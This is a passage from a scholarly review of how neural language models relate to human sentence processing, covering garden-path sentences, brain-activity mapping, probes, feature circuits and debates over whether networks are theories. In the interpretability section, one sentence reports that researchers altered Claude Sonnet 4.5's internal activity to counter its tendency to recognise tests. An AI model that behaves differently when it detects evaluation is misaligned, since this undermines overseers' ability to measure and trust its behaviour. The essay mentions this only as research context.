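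The match also seems to depend partly on the model's knowledge of language. In *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) examined copies of OLMo-2 7B saved during training. As training went on, predictions of brain activity improved more for the left hemisphere than for the right, and this difference emerged together with the model's command of formal features of language, such as grammar.

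Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested whether the order of GPT-2 XL's layers matches the order of events in the brain. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of the model's 48 layers, the researchers reduced the internal values to 50 numbers per word and used these to predict the brain signal at every moment from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it. They noted when each layer's prediction was most accurate.

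Deeper layers matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best match was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. In the temporal pole, the first layer matched best about 100 ms before the word began, and the last layer about 400 ms after. The middle superior temporal gyrus, close to the auditory cortex, showed no such order. Llama 2 gave similar results. The pattern resembles Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that early layers better predict fast reading measures and late layers better predict slow choices.

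The correlation of 0.85 describes how orderly the sequence is, not how much brain activity GPT-2 XL predicts. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether the order could arise simply because early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and middle layers a blend. They created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first layer with the last, and the real layers followed the brain's timing more closely than the artificial ones did. But the order doesn't show what any layer computes, and they note that a layer's function can change with the input.

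Goldstein and colleagues also tested hand-chosen features for sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning, which predicted the recordings less well and did not reproduce the order. This is a weak test of symbolic models. The syntactic features were labels for the word and a few words linked to it in the parse, and did not include parser steps or competing parses. The meaning features were internal values from another trained network. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that a different symbolic model might do better and have released their data so that others can try.

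### How much simple features explain

A formula with many adjustable weights can predict brain activity from any property of the text that happens to vary with it. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) reviews several studies that suggest this is happening. In some, untrained networks produced high correlations. In others, shuffling the words of sentences reduced the match only modestly. In one analysis with better controls, two simple features accounted for most of the variation that transformers could explain: the rate at which people heard the words, and static word vectors, which represent a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence.

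Ordinary stories make the problem hard to solve because sentences with different meanings usually contain different words too. A model that represents only the words can therefore appear to capture sentence meaning. Fodor and colleagues instead wrote 108 sentences in six sets that reused the same words in different roles. One set includes "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

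Thirty people read each sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner. For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues calculated the similarity between the two patterns of brain activity and between a model's two representations. They then tested whether pairs that were similar in the model were also similar in the brain. Unlike a mapping, this method fits no weights.

They compared four kinds of model. One averages the static vectors of the words, so "The girl fed the lamb" and "The lamb fed the girl" come out identical. Another uses the internal values of transformers. The third turns each sentence into a graph of events and participants. The last is a hybrid that sorts the words by role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on, and compares the vectors role by role. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs within the sets:

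| Model | With activity in the language network | With people's ratings of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of events | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative correlation means that sentence pairs the model represents as similar tend to produce dissimilar brain activity. This happens when two sentences share the same words but swap the words' roles. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which shared few words, every model had a positive correlation.

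The transformers do contain information about roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than any model in the table achieved. In the experiment, role information had little influence on the overall similarity of the transformers' internal values. A fitted mapping could give more weight to the few values that carry this information, so the result is compatible with GPT-2 XL's success on the podcast.

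The evidence for the role-based models is also weak. Their correlations with brain activity are barely above zero, and the hybrid relies on GPT-4 to label the roles. Parse trees alone, which are closer to the grammars that predict reading times, did poorly. Most puzzlingly, people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity for these pairs. Fodor and colleagues point out that the raters saw the sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Until researchers resolve this, it's unclear how much of the measured activity reflects the sentences' meaning.

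### From a match to a mechanism

Researchers can use a named quantity to test a specific claim, such as that the brain does more work where a parser closes more phrases. But a different mechanism may predict the same signal. Nai Ding and colleagues (2016) found peaks in brain activity at the rate at which listeners heard phrases and sentences, which seemed to show that the brain builds phrases. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* (ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin, 2022) points out that models that learn only associations between successive words can also predict these peaks. Stanojević and colleagues accordingly claim only to have ranked the models they compared, not to have ruled out others. Their step counts also leave nearly all of the fMRI signal unexplained.

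Mappings can predict more of the signal because they use many more values, but they don't show which computation produced the match. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) compare this predictive success to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted the movements of the planets from a false theory. They warn that neuroscientists could replace one black box, the brain, with another of similar complexity. They propose finding the mechanisms inside the networks and turning them into hypotheses that experiments on the brain can test.

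## Can a neural language model be made interpretable instead?

Serre and Pavlick's proposal depends on finding mechanisms inside a trained network and describing them in terms that people understand. If researchers can do that, they have less need for a separate symbolic model of the reader, because one network would provide both accurate predictions and steps that people can follow. Several groups have tried this with syntax, some using the same kinds of garden-path sentences as the reading experiments.

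### Decoding a parse from GPT-2

After "When the girl attacked the lamb", a parser has recorded the lamb as the object of "attacked", the subject of a new clause, or both, whereas GPT-2 has only numerical internal values. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes to recover a parser's state from those values. Their parser resembles Crocker's shift-reduce parser, except that it links words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. At each step it either links the top two words on its stack, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. The probe learns to pick the right action from GPT-2's internal values by training on the parsed sentences of the Penn Treebank.

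Eisape and colleagues compared three probes, each based on a different guess about how GPT-2 might store a parse. The first treats two words as unconnected if their internal values are far apart. The second passes the values for the top two words on the stack through a small neural network. The third has no stack and uses all the earlier words. The second probe produced the most accurate parses, which Eisape and colleagues took as evidence that GPT-2 represents syntax in a stack-like way. But the third probe predicted individual parsing actions better, and the researchers had built the stack into the second probe themselves.

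A successful probe does not show that GPT-2 uses the information, so Eisape and colleagues also changed GPT-2's internal values. They did this in small steps, in the direction that raised the probe's confidence in one parse, and then let GPT-2 finish its calculation. For "Even though the band left the party", they pushed towards the parse in which "left" has no object, and continuations such as "went on" became more likely. The largest average increase, in the second layer of GPT-2 small, was about eightfold. The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but that would be about twentyfold; eightfold is 3 bits. Edits guided by the other two probes did not have the expected effect. Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms.

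### Splitting the activity into features

A probe can find only what its designer trained it to find. Looking at single neurons avoids this problem, but one neuron often responds to unrelated things. Researchers found a neuron in an earlier language model that was active for song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of patterns, called features. It has many features, but only a few are active at a time. Its training uses no linguistic labels, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the text on which it is most active.

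Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used such features to study garden paths. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and repeated the analysis on Google's much larger Gemma-2-2b. They took 24 sentence beginnings from each of the three constructions in the reading experiments and chose one next token to stand for each parse:

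| Construction | Beginning | If the first parse is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "attacked" | After the politician signed the bill | comma | was |
| "found" | The guitarist knew the song | full stop | was |
| "fed" | The woman brought the mail | full stop | was |

The chosen tokens worked badly for the "fed" construction. When the start of the sentence allowed only the reduced relative, as in "The woman shown the mail", Pythia gave both tokens little probability and favoured "to", which fits either parse. Hanna and Mueller left this construction out of their main analysis, which therefore does not cover sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb. In the other two constructions, Pythia's predictions resembled readers' first choices. It favoured the comma in the "attacked" type, the stronger garden path, and "was" in the milder "found" type.

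To find the features responsible, they estimated how much the difference between the two probabilities would change if each feature were set to zero. They multiplied the feature's activity by the average slope of the difference with respect to that activity, measured at several points between zero and the actual value. They kept every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1. These features and the connections between them form a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for one behaviour. The circuit for the "attacked" type contained 65 features and the circuit for the "found" type contained 155, all of which the researchers labelled by hand.

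Most of the features detect a single word. One is active only on "the", and although that word is no evidence for either parse, the feature still shifted the probabilities. The later layers contain features that a linguist would recognise. One is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, another on the subjects of embedded clauses, and another mainly on objects and on nouns after prepositions. Some features have no clear meaning.

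Hanna and Mueller then tested the labels by changing the features. At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and moved the end-of-clause signal back from "bill" to "signed". "Was" then became more likely than the comma. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The edits also worked on nearly 16,000 sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, although the features came from only 48 sentences.

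The same kind of edit was less clean in Gemma. For the "found" type, it raised the probability of the full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", reversing their ranking, but more than 99 per cent of the probability went to other continuations, which the analysis did not examine.

### Both readings, and no repair

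The features also give evidence about whether a network holds several readings at once. When the beginning of a sentence was ambiguous, more than half of Pythia's features for each reading were active, at similar average strengths. So the network represents "bill" partly as an object and partly as a subject. This is weaker than carrying two complete parses forward, as an RNNG with a beam width of 2 does, and Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the network represents the two readings as mutually exclusive.

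They also used a probe of the type that Eisape and colleagues built, and it gave some probability to both parses. But it often did so for unambiguous sentences too, where one of the parses is impossible, so this result adds little evidence.

Hanna and Mueller looked for repair by asking questions about complete sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" for "The boy fed the chicken smiled". If the network repaired its first parse, it should answer by reusing the earlier subject and object features. If it reanalysed the sentence from scratch, it should build new syntactic features after the word that rules out the first parse. Pythia was unsuitable for this test because it scored exactly 50 per cent, mostly by giving the same answer to every question. Gemma answered 83 per cent correctly for the "found" type and 71 per cent for the "attacked" type.

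Gemma seemed to do neither. The features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those behind its predictions (0 and 0.2 per cent), and changing the earlier features made little difference to its accuracy. The most influential features were not syntactic. Many favoured the word "Yes" or "No", and some of those were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

This shows how Gemma answers a question, but not what happens inside it at "smiled", where a human reader slows down. Hanna and Mueller do not rule out circuits for reanalysis. But a transformer runs the same layers for every word, so any repair would have to happen within that ordinary computation. Nothing in the network obviously corresponds to the half-second repairs in Paape and colleagues' model.

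### Attention as memory retrieval

Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier words, may already have a psychological interpretation. In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis, the Lewis of the 2005 retrieval model, pointed out that it resembles cue-based retrieval. For each word, an attention head computes a query, a list of numbers that it compares with a key for every earlier word:

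```
match  =  (query · key) / √(length of the key)
weight =  e^match / (sum of e^match over all the words)
```

The weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each word's value, a third set of numbers, by that word's weight and adds the results. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) equates the query with the retrieval cues, the key with the index by which memory finds an item, and the value with the stored content.

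Suppose each matching cue adds 2 to a noun's match, and consider only the two nouns. In "The key to the cabinet are", "key" matches the cue for a subject and "cabinet" matches nothing, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In "The key to the cabinets are", each noun matches one cue and gets 0.5, so attention is split between them, as the retrieval model predicts.

The resemblance has limits, which Timkey and Linzen set out in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*. They built a recurrent network with a single attention head to come closer to the psychological theory:

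| | Lewis and Vasishth's parser | GPT-2 small | Timkey and Linzen's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievals per word | usually one or two | 144 | 1 |
| Result of a retrieval | one phrase | a weighted mixture of words | a weighted mixture of words |
| Source of the cues | the modeller | training | training |

The number of attention heads matters because Ryu and Lewis had to search GPT-2 for the few that track particular syntactic relations. Timkey and Linzen found one such head that was sensitive to a competing noun that matched the verb in number but not to one that matched it in meaning, and another that showed the opposite pattern.

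They tested their own network on an experiment in which people judged whether a verb could continue a phrase such as "The drawer with the handle". "Cuts" is a poor continuation, but people accepted it more often after "The drawer with the knife", because a knife can cut. People also accepted a poor continuation more often when the second noun matched the verb in number, and the two effects were additive. The network's attention showed both effects in the same direction as in people, and they were again additive, although nobody had specified a feature such as "can cut".

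The network was less accurate about the size of these effects. When there was no competitor, people correctly rejected 75 to 90 per cent of the bad continuations. The subject's share of the network's attention to the two nouns should correspond to that rate, but it was only 53 to 56 per cent. The network also showed stronger competition in number than in meaning, while people showed no difference. The network's surprisal matched people better on this point than its attention did.

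Researchers also need a linking hypothesis for attention. Ryu and Lewis proposed one in which interference increases as a head spreads its attention more widely, and *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) adopts a modified form of it. The entropy is 0.53 bits for the key and the cabinet and 1 bit for the key and the cabinets, but people read "are" faster in the sentence about the cabinets. So we can't predict from spread alone whether a competitor will slow a reader down or speed the reader up.

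Transformers match people less well beyond these familiar sentences. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, calculated surprisal from eleven models, which tests their predictions rather than attention itself. In sentences like the one about the key, a plural competitor lowered the surprisal of an ungrammatical plural verb by 2.4 bits on average, in line with human reading. However, nine of the eleven models also predicted an advantage for singular verbs after plural subjects, which reading experiments have not found. When the verb was inside a relative clause, as in "The lambs that the girl feed remained calm", the models disagreed with one another and none reproduced the human pattern.

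More human-like attention has not clearly helped either. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers whose attention to a word weakened either with distance or because of the words in between. The second kind of limit, which is closer to interference, fitted six collections of reading times best, but none of the limits improved significantly on ordinary attention.

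### Words and roles in a grid

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make the strongest claim that networks contain something like a symbolic model. They ask how a list of numbers can keep "The girl fed the lamb" apart from "The lamb fed the girl". Paul Smolensky, a member of the team, proposed a method in 1990. Give each word a vector and each role, such as subject or object, another vector. Multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in its role's vector, which gives a grid, and add up the grids. With invented vectors for the two nouns, this gives:

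```
girl = (1, 2)    lamb = (3, 1)    subject = (1, 0)    object = (0, 1)

                      girl subject,      lamb subject,
                      lamb object        girl object

words only, added     (4, 3)             (4, 3)

words × roles,        1  3               3  1
added                 2  1               1  2
```

Adding the words alone gives the same result for both sentences, but their grids differ. A final linear step turns each grid into a vector of the size the network uses.

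McCoy and colleagues test whether training produces an equivalent of this formula in a language model, since nobody builds it in. They choose a role for each word, fit the vectors so that the formula matches the network's internal values as closely as possible, and then replace those values with the formula's. If the output stays correct, the formula has captured what the rest of the network needs.

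They did this for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks, three of which were rewriting a sentence in the passive, in the present tense or as a question. When they replaced the model's values for the input with the formula's in every layer, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. They could also edit the structure. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pattern for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as though the economists were polite. Moving an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time, and 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks worked about 90 per cent of the time on average.

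In every task but arithmetic, the formula also worked for combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out when fitting it. So GPT-OSS seems to combine words with roles in a regular way instead of storing each combination separately.

A good fit does not show that the network uses exactly those roles, because the formula may draw distinctions that the network lacks. Nor does it explain how the network arrives at its values or uses them. The study used sentences built from templates and did not look at garden paths. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks only approximate symbols. A decoder they trained to reconstruct sentences from the activity in GPT-OSS's middle layer succeeded 71 per cent of the time, but 96 per cent of the time when given the formula's tidier version of that activity. The activity that the formula leaves out could be noise, or it could be part of what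 makes networks good at language.

### The four tests on a trained network

Researchers can name some of these networks' internal states, but the names mostly come from linguistics. Eisape and colleagues took their parses from a treebank and their actions from an existing parser. Ryu and Lewis looked for attention heads that connect verbs to subjects. Timkey and Linzen trained some versions of their network to predict combinatory categorial grammar categories as well as the next word, and these versions attended to the subject more often. The features in Hanna and Mueller's study emerged without labels, but recognising them took people who knew what a subordinate clause is. Hanna and Mueller had also tried using language models to label features, but the models did poorly on syntactic ones.

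Human labels can be wrong, so it is more informative when they fit. McCoy and colleagues compared several sets of roles for describing the activity at the full stop, where seven language models seem to store a summary of the whole sentence. Roles based on a word's position, such as third from the left and fourth from the right, fitted far better than roles from a parse of the sentence. But in the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order did not. A network may therefore store one sentence in different ways for different purposes.

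Tracing an output to its causes has gone worst. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the difference between the two continuations each circuit reproduced by itself. A complete circuit would score 1:

| Model | "Found" type | "Attacked" type |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.20 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The score of 3.48 means that the circuit exaggerated the difference, probably because it lacked many features that favour the garden path. To get a score close to 1, the researchers needed many hundreds of features for Pythia and more than a thousand for Gemma. Hale traced the high surprisal of "fell" to one improbable rule, whereas the choice between two tokens in these models has hundreds of causes, and many of those in the circuits are word detectors with no obvious bearing on the question.

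The best results come from predicting the effect of changing a part of the model. The edits to subject and object features had the predicted effect on both models, as did most of the edits to GPT-OSS. But the predictions covered only the outputs that the researchers had chosen to measure, and other changes produced surprises. Removing features that mattered for the "fed" construction raised Gemma's accuracy on questions about the "attacked" type from 71 to 79 per cent or lowered it to 60 per cent, depending on which features the researchers removed. No one would have expected this from the features' labels. With the small parser, we could predict which sentences would fail without "Part: fed".

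Claims about human readers need more evidence than claims about a network's internal states, which are easily refuted if the edit a label suggests has no effect. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out that a network can reproduce human behaviour without modelling the mental process the experiment was meant to study. They recommend comparing networks that differ in one component to find which components the behaviour depends on. Timkey and Linzen's single attention head is an example, although they do not know whether their network learned anything like the cues in retrieval theory.

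### How far this works for large models

Most of this evidence comes from small models or a few tasks. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose problems by their practical value in preparing for much more capable AI. Its motivating example is work in which Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counter its tendency to recognise tests. Sparse autoencoders are also still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes them as a valuable tool.

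Changing one internal state of a network can be useful even if the rest remains unexplained. But such successes will not necessarily help to explain garden paths, because a theory of comprehension has to give the steps in order, including the ones that fail. Psycholinguists do have an advantage over safety researchers, since they don't need to understand the largest models. The models that fit reading times best are about the size of GPT-2, and Pythia-70m is smaller still. The obstacle with Pythia-70m was labour, since Hanna and Mueller could not label many hundreds of features by hand. A reliable automatic way to label syntactic features would remove much of that work.

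## Does a model that can be read explain more than one that only predicts?

Labelling a network's features is slow, and whether it is worth doing depends on what psycholinguists want from a model. In *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, Shah and Varma (2025) put prediction first, arguing that if a model's performance matches people's, researchers may use it to predict behaviour on new material, even if nobody can say why it works. In August 2026, Shah, Varma and colleagues took a stricter view, writing that matching behaviour is not enough for an explanation and that one successful model shows at most that a match is possible.

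We can use both GPT-2 and a probabilistic grammar to calculate how a change in wording affects surprisal. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", for example, adding "who was" before "fed" lowers the surprisal of "remained" in both models. An explanation should also cover other readers, such as one who can hold only a single parse in mind or one who has more time. A modeller can limit a parser to a single parse and recalculate, but GPT-2 has no such setting.

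### Similar guesses, different computations

Different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, an idea that Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1960s and 1970s. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses Resnik's example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Someone who only counted the fish each animal caught could not tell the two methods apart.

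Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think psycholinguists have the same problem when they take surprisal from whichever language model fits best. In 2020, Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Roger Levy claimed that surprisal theory has the advantage of being "representation-agnostic", meaning that a researcher can calculate surprisal without choosing between parse trees and lists of numbers. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that the choice is still there but hidden, because the language model that supplies the probabilities has an internal representation, which differs from model to model.

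One study compared GPT-2 and Pythia with RoBERTa, a network of similar size that learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. People had given about 52,000 endings for 3,085 incomplete sentences, such as one about a man who hated bees and feared encountering a "hive", "swarm" or "nest". The study measured the probability that each network assigned to these endings after every layer. For 2,398 other sentence beginnings, it also counted how many of each layer's ten best guesses were real words.

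| | GPT-2 | Pythia | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | predict the next token | predict the next token | fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides |
| Probability of people's endings | jumps at the last layer | rises gradually | jumps at the last layer |
| Real words among the best guesses | many in most layers | few at first, many from about layer 10 of 13 | many at first, few in the middle, many at the end |

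One of the beginnings that people completed describes the ecosystem of Easter Island as "suffering from the effects of" something. At Pythia's second layer, its best guesses were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols. At its last layer, they included "climate", "disease" and "starvation". RoBERTa's final guesses included "deforestation" and "erosion". All three networks' guesses matched people's endings best at the last layer, but they changed across the layers in largely different ways.

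A weakness of the layer analysis is that it decodes every layer with the network's last step. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use one table both to turn tokens into internal values and to turn internal values back into tokens, so their early layers come out as words. Pythia has two separate tables, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute the difference in early layers to this. The brackets may therefore appear because the method decodes Pythia's early layers badly, not because those layers represent brackets. The comparison with people is also weaker than the phrase "similar fit" suggests. Pythia's final probabilities were much closer to GPT-2's (a correlation of 0.92) than to the human guesses (0.425).

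The general argument doesn't depend on these details. Multiple realizability is normal for a theory at Marr's computational level, and it affects grammars too, since a parser that keeps every parse gives the same surprisal whatever its strategy. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept this, but they think we should learn something from a computational theory that holds for every mechanism that could carry it out. Hale's grammar gives us the possible structures and the probability of each one. GPT-2 gives us the probabilities of the words, and to learn more we would have to find out what the network does.

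They see a warning in the misaligned reading times for Natural Stories. More than 120 papers cite the corpus, and surprisal predicted the misplaced times well enough that nobody noticed the error. They ask why surprisal, if it measures the effort at a word, fit the times of the wrong word. Part of the explanation may be harmless, because difficulty in self-paced reading often carries over to the next word. But the episode still shows that a good fit can depend little on the details of the theory.

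Two of their recommendations are harder to accept as they stand. They advise journal reviewers not to ask routinely for surprisal from the newest language model as a control, but without such a control, Nusbaumer and colleagues could not have shown that distance slows readers beyond what predictability explains. They also object to making language models forget in order to fit human data, because this starts from the data instead of a theory of memory. That objection is fair if researchers try many kinds of forgetting and keep the one that fits best. But if they choose one kind in advance because a theory of memory predicts it, the altered network tests the theory.

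### Can a trained network be a theory?

Piantadosi (2024) made the most ambitious claim for networks in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which first circulated in 2023. He argued that trained language models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than Chomsky's generative grammar, which explains what people know about their language partly by inborn principles.

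His argument starts with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to its square. The physicist writes one formula that covers both possibilities, where r is the distance:

```
force  =  α × 1/r  +  (1 − α) × 1/r²
```

If doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, the best value of α is 0 and the second law is right. If it cuts the force to a half, the best value is 1 and the first law is right. So fitting α also chooses between the two laws. According to Piantadosi, training a network does this on a huge scale, because different settings of its weights amount to different theories of the text.

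But the physicist learns something from α = 0 only because it is clear from the formula what 0 stands for. Piantadosi makes this point himself by rewriting the formula in an equivalent form in which it is harder to see which value of α gives which law. A neural network is like the rewritten formula, but with billions of parameters. He thinks the network contains a theory and calls finding it a research programme.

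Piantadosi points to how much neural networks learn without the principles that generative linguists had called necessary. A variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a set of tests of grammatical constructions, and he found no sign that anyone had submitted a minimalist grammar to it. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could learn such patterns from text without inborn rules, but weaker evidence about how people learn them.

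In a 2012 interview, Chomsky imagined closing the physics department and feeding a computer endless videos of the view from a window. The computer would predict what would happen next outside better than any physicist, but nobody would understand why it happened. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, similarly argued that a scientific theory has to give explanations that people can interpret. In their view, we learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we learn about how birds fly from aeroplanes.

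Piantadosi replied that language might not have a theory simple enough for us to grasp, just as nobody can explain why a particular oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on someone's eye. The example partly undercuts his argument, because physicists can explain air pressure even though they can't follow individual molecules. Garden-path effects seem more like pressure. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the slowdowns for the three constructions kept the same clear order across 2,000 readers, and a simple theory might be able to explain regularities of that kind.

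Two other critics, Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont, accused Piantadosi of a logical mistake, inferring that a model works as people do because it behaves as they do. Piantadosi answered that science is rarely deductive, and that a successful prediction makes a theory more likely to be true. That is correct, but how much more likely depends on the alternatives. If another mechanism would have predicted the same behaviour equally well, the success gives no reason to prefer either mechanism. The finding that GPT-2 and Pythia reach nearly the same probabilities by different routes is a reason to expect such cases often.

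### How Katzir's objections have aged

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, left aside whether a theory must be readable and argued that language models fail as descriptions of people. The paper's examples come from conversations with ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. Only some of the arguments depend on ChatGPT's failures in those conversations.

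English allows "the lamb that the girl fed and that the dog chased" but not "the lamb that the girl fed and that the dog chased the cat", because a gap in one of the joined clauses requires a gap in the other. Children learn this rule although they rarely hear relevant examples. In April 2023, GPT-4 preferred the ungrammatical phrase in such a pair, and Katzir and two colleagues had found the same failure in four earlier models. Katzir added that a larger model's success would not affect the argument, because the question is what a learner can learn from as much language as a child hears.

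This protects the argument from progress in AI and provides a way to test it. Researchers would have to train a network on 100 million words or fewer and check the rule. Piantadosi cites work suggesting that 10 to 100 million words are enough for a network to represent most features of syntax. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* notes, however, that networks trained on this amount of text are much less impressive than the large ones, and the question is still open.

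Katzir's second argument relies on a distinction between competence, which is what people know about their language, and performance, which is what they do with it under limits of time and memory. People know the rules for each clause in "The lamb that the girl that the dog chased fed remained calm" but still lose track, though they often succeed with more time. GPT-3.5 got a sentence of this kind wrong and did no better when Katzir told it to think longer, so he concluded that a language model's mistakes come from flawed knowledge.

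The example no longer works, because GPT-5 answered 98 per cent of Amouyal and colleagues' questions about doubly embedded sentences correctly. Newer models can also use additional time by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, as Shah and colleagues describe. But this sharpens the contrast with people, since a model that hardly ever fails does not explain why people do. Lewis and Vasishth's parser has the right rules but fails because two clauses in its memory are too similar, so it separates knowledge from its use, as Katzir asks.

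The third argument is that language models don't distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones. Katzir asked GPT-4 to continue a sentence whose subject was a little duck that had met some horses. It chose "are", which sounds natural after the horses but doesn't agree with the duck, over the odd but grammatical "destroys". The small grammar for the girl and the lamb makes the distinction automatically, giving "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" a tiny probability and "The girl fed lamb the" a probability of zero. A neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so its probabilities don't separate the two kinds of sentence in this way.

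Futrell and Mahowald don't accept that this disqualifies networks, because a system can be both probabilistic and grammatically structured, as a probabilistic grammar is. Linguists test networks with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The lambs are calm" and "The lambs is calm". The two sentences are otherwise about equally likely, so a lower probability for the second reflects the grammatical error. These tests show that networks are sensitive to grammar, but they don't give networks a boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

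Katzir's last example somewhat weakens the argument it was meant to support. GPT-4 missed the pattern in strings such as "aabbbccddd", which have as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. No context-free grammar can generate exactly this set of strings, so the parsers that Hale used would also fail, although combinatory categorial grammars can handle such patterns. Katzir and other colleagues have also trained networks to find the shortest description of their data instead of using the standard method, and these networks learned similar patterns perfectly. The problem may therefore lie in the training method rather than in networks themselves.

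### What is left for symbols to explain

The older case for symbolic models rested on abilities that neural networks seemed to lack. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "The girl fed the lamb" can also understand "The lamb fed the girl". A symbolic model guarantees this ability because it builds both sentences from the same parts, but the networks of the time did not guarantee it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that this evidence no longer supports the case for symbolic models. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training text shared.

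People are also less systematic than the argument assumed. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues cite experiments in which people's shortcuts resemble the behaviour of trained networks more than that of a purely symbolic model. The errors people make on garden-path sentences fit this view. A reader who has the right grammar should be able to say that the girl did not feed the lamb, but most answers to such questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the mind works by processing symbols step by step needs new kinds of evidence.

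They list reaction times among what a full comparison should include, and psycholinguists already have data on these. Productivity can't show whether readers repair a parse, but a delay of nearly half a second that appears in some readings and not others is at least the right kind of evidence, though it doesn't show that what readers repair is a tree.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between Piantadosi and the critics. They write that language models do not replace linguistic theories, which still best describe what people know about grammar. But they think networks have changed which theories of learning look plausible. They mainly argue against the inference that a network trained on strings of words can only represent patterns in strings. People also learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they know only sounds.

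Futrell and Mahowald compare linguistic theory to Mendel's laws of inheritance. Biologists kept the laws after the discovery of DNA and used the molecule to understand them better. They add that it would have been odd to refuse to look at DNA on the grounds that only Mendel's ratios counted as the study of inheritance. Some linguists distrust this attempt at reconciliation. Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz called the centrism of the original article "an illusion". Futrell and Mahowald do think that networks favour one side, because networks descend from a tradition that explains language by patterns of use, and so their success first supports that tradition. But they would count it as a striking victory for generative linguists if researchers found the structures of generative grammar in trained networks.

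People also sometimes confuse whether the trained model or the architecture is supposed to be the theory. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, agrees that language models do not refute generative grammar, but complains that critics often attack the trained model when they should examine the architecture. Linguists distinguish an adult's grammar, which corresponds to the trained weights, from the inborn capacity to learn a grammar, which corresponds to the architecture.

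This helps the case for networks as explanations, because their architecture is readable. An engineer can describe a transformer and its training task in a few pages. But the architecture alone explains very little about sentence reading. Oh and Schuler's Pythia models shared one architecture, yet their fit to reading times depended on their size and how much text they were trained on. The predictions come from the weights, so an explanation of reading would have to be found there.

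### Languages that people could not learn

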